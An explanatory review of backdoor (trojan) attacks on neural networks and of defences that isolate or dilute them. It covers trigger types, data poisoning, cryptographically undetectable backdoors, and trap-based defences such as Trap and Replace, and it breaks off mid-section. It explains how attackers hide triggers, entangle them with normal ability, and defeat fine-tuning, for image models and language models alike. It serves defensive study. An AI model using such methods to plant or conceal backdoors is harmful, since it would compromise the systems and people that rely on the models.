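# Suppressing neural network backdoors by isolating them or diluting them with ensembles

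## Backdoors, and how their suppression is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network then outputs the target label, which an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs it works as its users expect. Attackers usually create a backdoor by altering some training examples so that the trigger and the target label appear together, and the network learns to associate them during ordinary training. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered.

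In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations of a neural network backdoor. They trained a detector of American road signs on pictures in which some stop signs carried a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, and were labelled "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have had no reason to suspect it.

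Most experiments use smaller pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker stamps a small patch on 5,000 of the training images, a poisoning rate of 10%, and relabels them all "airplane". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, ran an attack of this kind on a small image network. The network still classified 90.46% of ordinary test images correctly, but it classified 99.93% of images with the trigger as the target label.

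### Kinds of trigger

Researchers call the patch attack BadNets, after the paper. A patch is easy for a person to spot, and many later attacks differ mainly in how they hide the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended attack, which mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image, so each pixel becomes α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original, with α small. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced an attack that bends the image slightly and smoothly instead of adding a pattern. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong on 28% of the WaNet set, and on less than 8% for each of four older attacks.

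In an input-specific attack, every image gets its own trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate the triggers and penalised it for repeating them. A trigger made for one image mostly fails on another. With mismatched triggers, their CIFAR-10 classifier still gave the right label 88.16% of the time. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) also gives each image its own trigger, but makes the triggers invisible to people.

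All these attacks normally change labels, so someone inspecting the training set could find a frog labelled "airplane". Clean-label attacks remove that clue by leaving the labels unchanged. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) introduced the best-known one, SIG, in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. It adds a faint signal (for road signs, a sinusoidal ripple of brightness) only to images that already belong to the target class. Because the network can recognise those images without the signal, the attacker has to alter more of them to make the network rely on it. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened quickly once the altered share of the target class fell below 20%. In CIFAR-10, 20% of one class is 1,000 images, or 2% of the whole training set, so readers need to check whether a reported percentage refers to the class or the whole set.

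Backdoors in text need other triggers, and Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) tested the three common ones in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. The first inserts a rare word such as "cf", and the second appends a fixed phrase. The third, HiddenKiller, paraphrases the whole text into an unusual sentence structure, so no single word reveals the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes this structure as a subordinate clause ("when...") followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate.

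Experiments commonly use a poisoning rate of 10%, which is far more than an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues put a backdoor into a face-recognition system by using 57 altered pictures in a training set of about 600,000. The system then identified people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the target person more than 90% of the time.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Write *f* for the classifier, *T* for the set of test images *x* with their true labels *y*, *t* for the target label, and *G(x)* for the image *x* after the attacker has added the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier gets right:

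$$\mathrm{CA}(f)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : f(x)=y\}|}{|T|}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from the other classes that receive the target label:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t,\ f(G(x))=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t\}|}$$

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also excludes images of the target class from the ASR. If the target class is "airplane", a model that labels a patched airplane as an airplane is correct, and counting such images as successful attacks would give even a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%.

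The baseline ASR is the same fraction for a model *f*₀ that never had the backdoor. It is above zero because every classifier makes mistakes, and some inputs are misclassified as the target label. A defence can't realistically be expected to reduce the ASR below this baseline.

In the CIFAR-10 attack, the backdoored network classifies 9,046 of 10,000 ordinary test images correctly. With the patch added to the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes, it labels 99.93% of them, about 8,994, as airplanes. A network without the backdoor would also label some of these images as airplanes by mistake. Zhu and colleagues also trained the network on unpoisoned data and got a clean accuracy of 91.19%, an error rate of 8.81%. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, and the patch does not itself confuse the network, it would label about 0.98% of the 9,000 patched images, or 88, as airplanes.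 An ASR of 1% is therefore the best a defence can be expected to achieve.

Both assumptions can fail, the second one badly. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign network without a backdoor, and its accuracy still fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried yellow squares. The problem is worse for text. Chapagain and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA-2 to classify clean film reviews as positive or negative, then added triggers to the test reviews. Accuracy was 96.12% with rare words, 93.94% with the inserted phrase and 78.99% with the syntactic paraphrase. With only two labels, every mistake on a negative review counts as a success for an attacker whose target is "positive", so the baseline for the paraphrase attack is probably near 20%. The ASR of 19.96% left by their repair method therefore does not show that the repair failed, because the repaired model was about as accurate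 on paraphrased reviews (79.35%) as the clean model.

Neither measure means much alone. Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 case, the poisoned network classifies only 73 fewer images correctly than the clean one. A useless model can also have a low ASR, since a classifier that answers "ship" to everything has an ASR of zero. The table compares these cases with two defences that Zhu and colleagues tested against the patch attack. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network a little. In PDB, the defender plants a protective backdoor.

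| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 91.19% | about 1% (estimate) |
| Backdoored, no defence | 90.46% | 99.93% |
| Fine-pruning | 87.21% | 5.63% |
| PDB | 81.60% | 0.21% |
| Answers "ship" to everything | 10% | 0% |

PDB loses 886 correct answers in 10,000 and brings the attack's success rate below the baseline. Fine-pruning loses 325, but the attack still succeeds on roughly one in eighteen triggered images. The better choice depends on how often attacks will occur and how much harm a successful one would do, so no single score can determine it.

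Most papers report only clean accuracy and ASR, which can both look good even when a repair has failed. Some repairs use gradient ascent to train the network to do worse on the poisoned examples, which lowers the probability of the target label. Other labels then become more probable, but nothing in the procedure favours the correct one. A repaired CIFAR-10 network that labelled every patched image "truck" would have an ASR of zero, but the attacker could still make it fail at will. Chapagain and colleagues therefore measure triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label, and compare it with that of a cleanly retrained model. In the LLaMA-2 test with paraphrases, a rival method reduced the ASR to 5.96%, well below the likely baseline, but triggered accuracy was 66.89%, 12 points below the clean model's. The extra errors must mostly be positive reviews that the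 model now labelled negative. The gap is an average over three runs that varied a lot, so its exact size means little, but an ASR far below the baseline is still a reason for suspicion.

### What the defender holds

Developers get datasets, computing services and finished models from outsiders. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning* that the attacker's control grows in that order while the defender's shrinks. Three situations matter for isolating or diluting a backdoor.

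A developer who trains on somebody else's data is in the strongest position to defend against a backdoor, because they hold the poisoned examples and control the training. They can search for suspicious examples and drop them, train many models on different portions of the data and let them vote, or attach a trap, a deliberately unprotected part of the network meant to learn the backdoor first. The attacker has acted only through the data. Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer has no trusted examples and does not know whether the data are poisoned.

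Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to search, but they usually have a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples. With it they can retrain the model lightly, look for the neurons that carry the backdoor, or try to extract the backdoor into a separate model that serves as a detector. They can also check inputs as they arrive, such as by comparing the model's answers on several altered copies of one image. The attacker may be stronger in this setting. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker who did the training could choose the loss function as well as the data, and both WaNet and the input-specific attack, in their original form, assume this control.

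In the last situation, the defender has several models of uncertain origin, such as a few versions of one language model from a public repository. None can be trusted on its own, but models made by different people are unlikely to share a trigger and a target label. The defender can let the models vote, or average their weights if they have the same architecture. Neither method requires the training data or, in principle, a clean set.

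A developer who controls the training also ends up with a finished model and can use any defence designed for one, but the reverse does not apply to someone who has only the finished model.

### Why fine-tuning often fails

Fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little more on the clean set, often fails to remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American road signs, kept its early layers, and retrained the last ones from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the yellow square. A network without the backdoor, put through the same process, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The square lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the retrained backdoored network and by 2.5 points in the other.

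This happened because some neurons in the early layers became active only when the square was present, and they still did so in the Swedish network. Retraining every layer may not help, because a neuron that is inactive on clean images contributes nothing to the error on them, so training on those images barely changes the weights attached to it.

A lower poisoning rate can also make a backdoor harder to remove. According to *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), a network trained at a 10% rate represents triggered and clean inputs in clearly separate regions, so retraining only the final layer breaks the link to the target label. At 1%, the two kinds of input are mixed together and the backdoor survives. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor planted with 500 patched images may therefore be harder to remove than one planted with 5,000, and tests at the customary 10%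 overstate how well fine-tuning works.

Isolation concentrates the backdoor in something the defender can identify, such as a branch of the network, a companion model, a set of training examples or a group of neurons. The defender then removes that part or uses it to detect triggered inputs. This works only to the extent that the backdoor can be separated from the network's normal abilities, and some attacks are designed to entangle the two. Dilution leaves the backdoor in place and combines the model with others that don't share it. Neither method relies on clean examples to overwrite the backdoor. As an example of dilution, suppose one of three models classifies a ship with a trigger patch as an airplane with 99% confidence, while the other two classify it as a ship with 90% confidence. Averaging the three gives "ship" about 60% and "airplane" at most 40%. If two of the three models had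 the same backdoor, the average would favor "airplane" instead.

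## Why a backdoor might be separable from normal ability

Every isolation method assumes that the link from trigger to target label is simpler than the network's real task. Recognising an airplane in a CIFAR-10 photograph requires a network to combine edges, colours and shapes that vary from picture to picture, while a patch backdoor only requires it to detect one patch that looks the same in all 5,000 poisoned images. If the simpler rule takes fewer training steps and fewer neurons, a defender can look for the backdoor in what the network learns first or in a small group of neurons. The early layers of the road-sign network contained neurons active only for the yellow square, which is consistent with this assumption.

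Networks that nobody has attacked show the same tendency. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes networks, trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, that rely on whether the background is water or land. Training rewards the right label however the network reaches it, so the network often learns an easy cue instead of the intended one. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and the survey treats data poisoning as a way of planting such a cue on purpose. The survey also notes that networks sometimes rely on a misleading cue that is no easier to learn, and that they are more likely to rely on cues that are less noisy than the relevant features. In a patch attack the trigger has almost no noise, since nearly every training image with the patch carries the target label. The network may therefore learn the trigger early partly because it is reliable,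 and an attacker can change how reliable it is.

### A small branch learns the trigger first

Zhu and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10. They took WRN-16-1, a small 16-layer image network, and added a short second branch from the image to the final classifier, with only two convolutional layers. The network's prediction was the average of the two branches' class probabilities. They trained it on poisoned data for five epochs (passes through the training set), under five attacks. In the early epochs, the short branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch. After one epoch of the patch attack, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the short branch's internal representation, while clean images were scattered. In the main branch, clean images grouped by class and poisoned images were scattered, often near their true classes.

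Their explanation concerns gradients, which determine how far each training step moves each weight. Write *L* for the training loss, *θ* for a branch's weights, *f* for the features it computes, *W* for the weights of the shared classifier and *z* for the resulting class scores. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot W\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

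At random initialisation, the first factor was about equally large in both branches and pointed in almost the same direction. Poisoned images all contain the same pattern, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. Both branches therefore receive a strong signal from the poisoned images. They differ in the last factor, which measures how much the features change when the weights change. Zhu and colleagues argue that this factor is much larger for the short branch on poisoned images. A shallow network responds more readily to a simple pattern, and they also gave this branch an attention module, which multiplies the features by a map of important image regions and so concentrates the gradient on the patch.

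Averaging the two outputs then widens the lead. Let *p*ₕ and *p*ₒ be the probabilities that the short and the main branch give to the target label for one poisoned image. The loss is −log((*p*ₕ + *p*ₒ)/2), and its derivative with respect to the short branch's score for that label is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_h}=-\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{p_h+p_o}$$

The main branch has the same expression with the two probabilities exchanged. When the short branch is at 50% and the main branch is at 5%, the short branch's signal is about five times as strong (0.25 against 0.0475). Zhu and colleagues measured the ratio of the two branches' full score gradients over the first six epochs. The ratio passed 20 on images poisoned by the patch attack and 1,000 on images poisoned by the clean-label attack SIG, but stayed near 1 on clean images.

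The effect does not last, as Zhu and colleagues note that the main branch eventually memorises the backdoor too. The averaging may explain why. If the short branch gives the target label a probability of 100% and the main branch gives it 0%, the average is 50% and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The main branch can still reduce that loss by learning the backdoor. When they later adjusted the branches' weights for each image, but added no loss terms to keep the branches apart, the ASR of the patch attack was still 99.91%. A defender can therefore make use of the backdoor being learned early, but needs something else to keep it out of the main network afterwards.

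The experiment also doesn't prove that a short branch is enough by itself, because the attention module helps too. When Zhu and colleagues removed that module from their full defence, patch and blended triggers still failed completely, but the ASR of WaNet, the attack that bends images, rose from 1.33% to 81.41%. The assumption holds better for a fixed patch than for a subtle distortion.

### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

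Separation also depends on what the network learned before it was exposed to the poisoned data. Zhu and colleagues compared how two versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, represent patched CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned images gathered in a sparse and fairly isolated region in the version pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, but mixed with the clean ones in the version that started from random weights. The comparison uses two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so it shows a tendency but doesn't measure the degree of separation.

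A pretrained network already has features for ordinary shapes and textures, so it needs only modest changes to classify clean images. The link from the patch to the target label is new, so it makes up a large part of what fine-tuning adds. A trap can absorb that addition while the original network keeps its abilities. A network trained from scratch must learn ordinary features and the trigger at the same time, so a trap may pick up easy clean examples along with the poisoned ones.

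Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by fine-tuning clean pretrained ones. This gives isolation methods for text an advantage, and Zhu and colleagues argue that it limits these methods' use for image networks trained from scratch. Their test on fine-tuned networks is consistent with this explanation but can't settle it. A one-block trap was enough to reduce the attack success rate of a patch attack on a pretrained 12-block vision transformer to 2.69%, but trap size also hardly mattered for patch attacks on a network trained from scratch.

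The mixing is probably limited to early training. Finished networks poisoned at a 10% rate represent triggered and clean inputs in clearly separate regions (see the previous section). A defence that inspects the finished network may therefore find a separation that a trap could not use during the first epochs.

### Attacks that entangle the backdoor with the real task

An attacker can undermine the assumption that a backdoor is separable from normal ability by making the trigger insufficient on its own. In TaCT, a source-specific attack, the trigger works on only one class. The attacker might relabel patched frogs as airplanes, then add patched ships, cats and trucks with their true labels. The network must then both detect the patch and recognise a frog. A small trap that detects the patch but recognises frogs poorly will get conflicting labels for the same patch.

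In an all-to-all attack, each triggered image gets the label of the class that follows its true class in the list, so the output depends on both the trigger and the true class. If the ten classes are equally common among the poisoned images, each label appears on 10% of them, and the trigger alone gives no information about the label. A defender therefore has no direct link from trigger to label to isolate, because the network can carry out the attack only by using its normal ability to recognise the object.

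Qi and colleagues (2023) introduced two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, against defences that rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster inside the network. Both attacks use a weaker trigger during training than at test time. Adap-Blend blends only some pieces of a picture into each triggered training image, while Adap-Patch spreads several different patches across the triggered images. Both also leave the true labels on some of these images, so the trigger doesn't always appear with the target label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as evidence that an informed attacker can defeat these defences.

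WaNet uses a milder form of the same technique. According to Zhu and colleagues, it distorts an additional 20% of the training images without changing their labels. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a CIFAR-10 training set contains 5,000 distorted images relabelled as the target class and 10,000 that keep their original labels. Only a third of the distorted images are relabelled, which helps explain why a trap needs more epochs to learn this attack.

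Entangling has drawbacks for the attacker. A source-specific trigger doesn't work on other classes, and the network may learn the backdoor less well from a weak training trigger. Zhu and colleagues also optimised triggers to make the network's features for poisoned images resemble those for clean ones. The resulting model had an ASR of 80.84% and a clean accuracy of 75.58%, both well below those of the ordinary patch attack. They think this concealment transfers poorly when the victim trains without the attacker's special loss. An attacker who supplies only data has limited control over how the victim's network represents it.

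### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other objects as cats when hats were pasted onto them. But a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a detector would have no obvious basis for flagging it.

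A network can behave as if it has a backdoor even when nobody has altered its training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary network label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of most injected backdoors in networks trained on clean data. A method that removes every strong link between a small pattern and a label would remove some of these natural links too.

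Any defence therefore needs an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. If the defender expects a small trigger, the attacker can use a large one, such as the hat. If the defender expects poisoned examples to make the network worse on clean ones, a clean-label attack may evade the defence. An attacker can also try to violate the simplicity assumption.

As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature *φ*, let *g*(*k*) be the average output on examples that have the feature, such as the margin by which the network favours their assigned label, when *k* training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

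$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

An effective attack has a low *g*(0) and a high *g*(*p*), where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. They assume that no other feature is stronger than the backdoor, arguing that a stronger feature would itself make a better trigger and that a defence would have no reason to pick out the weaker one. If this holds and a linear approximation of how each training example affects the output is accurate enough, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem.

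To check the assumption, they trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each of eight attack settings, usually on random halves of the data. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned image had at least a 97% chance of ranking above a clean one by estimated strength. In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned, the figure was 60.9%. Half the data already contained enough poisoned images to complete the backdoor, so adding another had almost no effect, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99.34%. The argument therefore has a gap, because the output has to rise steeply somewhere between 0 and *p*, but the method measures the slope at only one point, where a very effective backdoor can look weak.

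With a faster approximation, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of a training set in which 1.5% of the examples were poisoned. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.90% to 85.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. Their impossibility argument rules out only a detector that works for all data and all triggers. A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor by relying on an assumption that happens to hold, or by accepting the loss of some natural features along with the trigger. A clean dataset can also provide information that the poisoned data lack.

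### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show a different kind of limit. In its setting, an attacker trains a network and delivers it to a client. The paper's first construction works for any classifier. It treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A circuit beside the classifier checks the signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

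Someone who can only query the model cannot detect this backdoor, but the checking circuit is present in the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone inspecting the weights could easily find it. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable through queries and still occupy a separate component that a defender could cut out.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained first-layer weights. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction, and adding that direction to an input changes its classification. Telling this distribution from the ordinary one would require efficiently solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. However, this guarantee reveals little about how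 much power the secret gives. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in one version of this construction, people without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides. Their own construction extends to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, and even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. But the secret in their construction makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and does not force a chosen label.

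An undetectable backdoor can still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor without finding it, as long as the trigger is small compared with the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to work either. They prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but gradient descent never changes it, which protects the signature backdoor. Their paper leaves open whether the random-weight backdoors can survive in the same way.

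Two years later, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) replied directly with a proof that a backdoor can be removed without being detected when the true labels have a suitable structure. Suppose the labels are close to a linear function of *n* input values, and the model is accurate on most inputs. To label a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two other points on a line through it. Each point, taken alone, is a random draw from the ordinary inputs, where the model is probably right. The defender extrapolates from the two answers, repeats this with new points and takes the median. The number of queries does not grow with *n*, but errors can grow by a factor proportional to *n*. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor, but it does require structure in the true labels, and no linear rule of this kind is known for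 photographs of frogs and airplanes.

Attacks have moved closer to practical networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a sparse signal to the final layers of a pretrained image classifier and mask it with random noise. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6%, and fine-tuning reduced it only inconsistently. They prove that finding the signal is computationally hard, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a noise-added version of the clean one. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such weights.

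Eggen and colleagues' own attack challenges isolation more directly. It amplifies a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, then finds an input pattern that pushes images along it. Removing that direction could also remove some of the network's normal ability to tell the classes apart. In their tests, fine-pruning and adding noise to the weights could not neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. However, the backdoor is only conjectured to be undetectable, and the attacker must be able to edit the weights.

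An attacker who acts only through labels has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a training procedure that installs a backdoor from labelled examples also learns the trigger rule. A defender with as many examples, each marked as triggered or not, could run the same procedure to get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule and assumes the defender has the marked examples, whereas a developer with a poisoned training set still has to work out which examples carry the trigger.

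## Trapping the backdoor in a removable part of the network

A developer who cannot tell which training examples carry the trigger can still train on all of them if the backdoor ends up in a trap, a part of the model that they can remove afterward. They can delete a trap that runs alongside the network without replacing it, but if the trap is at the end of the network, they have to train a replacement on clean data.

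### A classification head that the developer replaces

In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) split an image classifier into a stem and a classification head. The stem contains most of the layers and turns an image into features, and the small head turns those features into a label. In WRN-16-1, the CIFAR-10 network from the two-branch experiment, the stem had 11 convolutional layers and the head had the last two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. They then attached a second head to the stem to reconstruct the input image from the stem's features.

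In the first stage, they trained all three parts together on the poisoned data. With *θ*ₛ, *θ*꜀ and *θ*ᵣ for the weights of the stem, the classification head and the reconstruction head, the joint loss is

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_c,\theta_r}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\mathrm{clf}}(x)+\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x)\right],\qquad L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x)=\|\hat{x}-x\|_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x})$$

Here *L*_clf is the usual classification loss and *x̂* is the redrawn image. TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises grainy images. The main experiments used *λ*₁ = 10 and *λ*₂ = 0.1.

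Suppose a training image shows an automobile with a trigger and carries the label "airplane". In ordinary training, the stem can fit that label by giving the image the features of an airplane. The reconstruction loss penalizes this, because the reconstruction head could not redraw an automobile from airplane features. The network still has to link the trigger to "airplane" somewhere, and it can do so in the classification head, which the reconstruction loss doesn't constrain. Wang and colleagues plotted the stem's features for an attack called ℓ₂-invisible, which adds a faint perturbation to the image. The triggered automobiles lay among the clean airplanes when the network was trained without the reconstruction head, but among the clean automobiles when it was trained with it.

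A stem trained by reconstruction probably still encodes the trigger, because an accurate copy of a patched image includes the patch, but it has not learned to associate the trigger with a label. The total-variation term may also remove some fine-grained triggers. In the ℓ₂-invisible attack, the final attack success rate fell from 3.32% with *λ*₂ = 0 to 0.74% with *λ*₂ = 0.1 and 0.28% with *λ*₂ = 1.

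In the second stage, the developer discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head from random weights on the clean set. For CIFAR-10, this set had 2,500 images, 5% of the training set's size. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so the new head is not trained on any examples that pair the trigger with "airplane".

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the average ASR fell from 97.95% to 4.75%, and the average clean accuracy fell from 88.54% to 82.93%. A model with that accuracy and no backdoor would have an ASR of about 1.9% if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels. The defence reached that level for some attacks, such as the clean-label attack SIG (0.02%), but not for others, such as the blended attack (10.59%) and a trigger shaped like a watermark (12.66%). I-BAU, which repairs a finished model, was the best rival method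 on average, with an ASR of 9.79% and a clean accuracy of 79.79%.

Accuracy fell less on GTSRB, a set of German road sign images in 43 classes. Averaged over nine attacks, clean accuracy fell from 96.38% to 95.23% and the ASR from 97.94% to 1.41%. On larger photographs from 12 ImageNet classes, the average ASR over four attacks was still 6.21%, even though the clean set was proportionally twice as large.

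### Where the backdoor went

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the defence one at a time to test whether the backdoor moves into the head. When they replaced the head but left out the reconstruction task, the ASR was 99.99% for ℓ₂-invisible, 51.87% for the watermark, 45.81% for a clean-label patch attack and 26.96% for SIG. In those networks the backdoor had reached the stem, much as it had the early layers of the American road-sign network. When they kept the reconstruction task but did not replace the head, the ASR stayed above 92% for all four attacks. With both steps, the ASR was 0.72%, 12.01%, 5.37% and 0.01% respectively, averaged over three runs.

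The weight on reconstruction also has to be large. With *λ*₁ = 1, the ASR of the ℓ₂-invisible attack was still 53.77%, and it fell below 1% only at *λ*₁ = 10. Doubling the weight to 20 had no further benefit and lowered clean accuracy by more than two points, probably because the stem then kept features useful for reconstructing images instead of those needed for classification.

The number of clean images hardly affected the backdoor. Reducing it from 2,500 to 250 left the ASR of the ℓ₂-invisible attack about the same, at 0.77%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.01% to 72.00%. If the clean images were overwriting the backdoor, as in fine-tuning, using fewer should have left more of it behind. The result fits the explanation that the backdoor disappeared with the old head and the clean images only taught the new head to classify.

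Most of the lost accuracy comes from that second stage. Under ℓ₂-invisible, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 89.28%. Retraining the head on 2,500 images without the reconstruction task gave 85.08%, and adding the task gave 84.01%. Retraining the head therefore accounts for about four of the five lost points, and the stem's added reconstruction task for about one.

The developer has to choose a head that is large enough to hold the backdoor and small enough to relearn from the clean set. When the head was only the final layer, the ASR stayed between 96% and 99.99% in four attacks. A single layer can only weigh features that the stem has already computed, so most of the trigger recognition probably had to happen in the stem. With a head of five layers, the ASR was about as low as with three, or lower, but 2,500 images were too few to train the head well. Clean accuracy fell by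 a further 9 to 11 points in three of the attacks and by 2.6 points in the fourth.

The experiments used poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the results changed little. They did not include 1%, a rate at which backdoors can be harder to remove. Each of the ten attacks used a single fixed trigger. None warped the image, as WaNet does, or gave each image its own trigger.

### A shortcut that the developer deletes

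*Trap and Replace* needs clean data to rebuild the classification head because the head is the only route from the stem to a label. A trap on a second, parallel route would avoid this need. Networks such as ResNet-18 already have short routes called skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) multiplied these connections by a factor between 0 and 1, measured how clean accuracy and the ASR changed, and proposed suppressing the connections and then fine-tuning the model, which still requires clean images. Zhu and colleagues' defence, Trapping and Removing, instead adds a new shortcut before training and deletes it afterwards.

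The shortcut runs from the input image to the network's final classifier, which both routes share. It has one convolutional block for each time the original network halves the image's width and height, so WRN-16-1 gets two blocks and ResNet-18 gets three. Each block contains the attention module that helps it focus on a trigger. For vision transformers, the shortcut is a small transformer with half as many blocks as the original.

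During training, the prediction for an image *x* is a weighted average of the two branches' class probabilities:

$$P(x)=w_o P_o(x)+w_h P_h(x),\qquad w_o+w_h=1$$

The subscript *o* stands for the original, main branch and *h* for the shortcut, or honeypot. The choice of weights matters because each branch's gradient is multiplied by its weight. The shortcut learns the trigger first, as the two-branch experiment found, but it also learns some easy clean images. The main branch needs enough weight to learn those images too, or the network loses what it learned from them when the developer removes the shortcut, but with too much weight the main branch also learns the backdoor.

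Fixed weights did not give both high clean accuracy and a low ASR. Under the patch attack, with the extra losses described below in place, weights of 0.5 each gave an ASR of 0% but a clean accuracy of only 82.22%. Giving the main branch a weight of 0.8 raised accuracy to 85.09% and the ASR to 47.70%. At 0.9, accuracy was 88.71%, but the ASR was 92.28%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore set the weights separately for each image, according to how uncertain each branch is. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when a branch is certain and log 10, about 2.30, when it considers ten classes equally likely:

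$$E(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=\frac{E(P_h)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}$$

The less certain branch gets the larger weight. As an example, take a picture of a frog early in training. Suppose the shortcut gives "airplane" a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% evenly among the nine remaining classes. The main branch gives "frog" 60% and divides the other 40% in the same way. The shortcut's entropy is 0.078 and the main branch's is 1.552, so

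$$w_o=\frac{1.552}{1.552+0.078}\approx 0.95,\qquad w_h\approx 0.05$$

If the frog is a clean image labeled "frog", the combined prediction gives that label a probability of 57%, and training pushes the main branch to become more certain of "frog", as intended. But the formula sets the weights from confidence alone, so they are the same if the frog carries a patch and the label "airplane". The combined prediction then gives "airplane" a probability of 9%, and training pushes the main branch, which has 95% of the weight, toward the backdoor.

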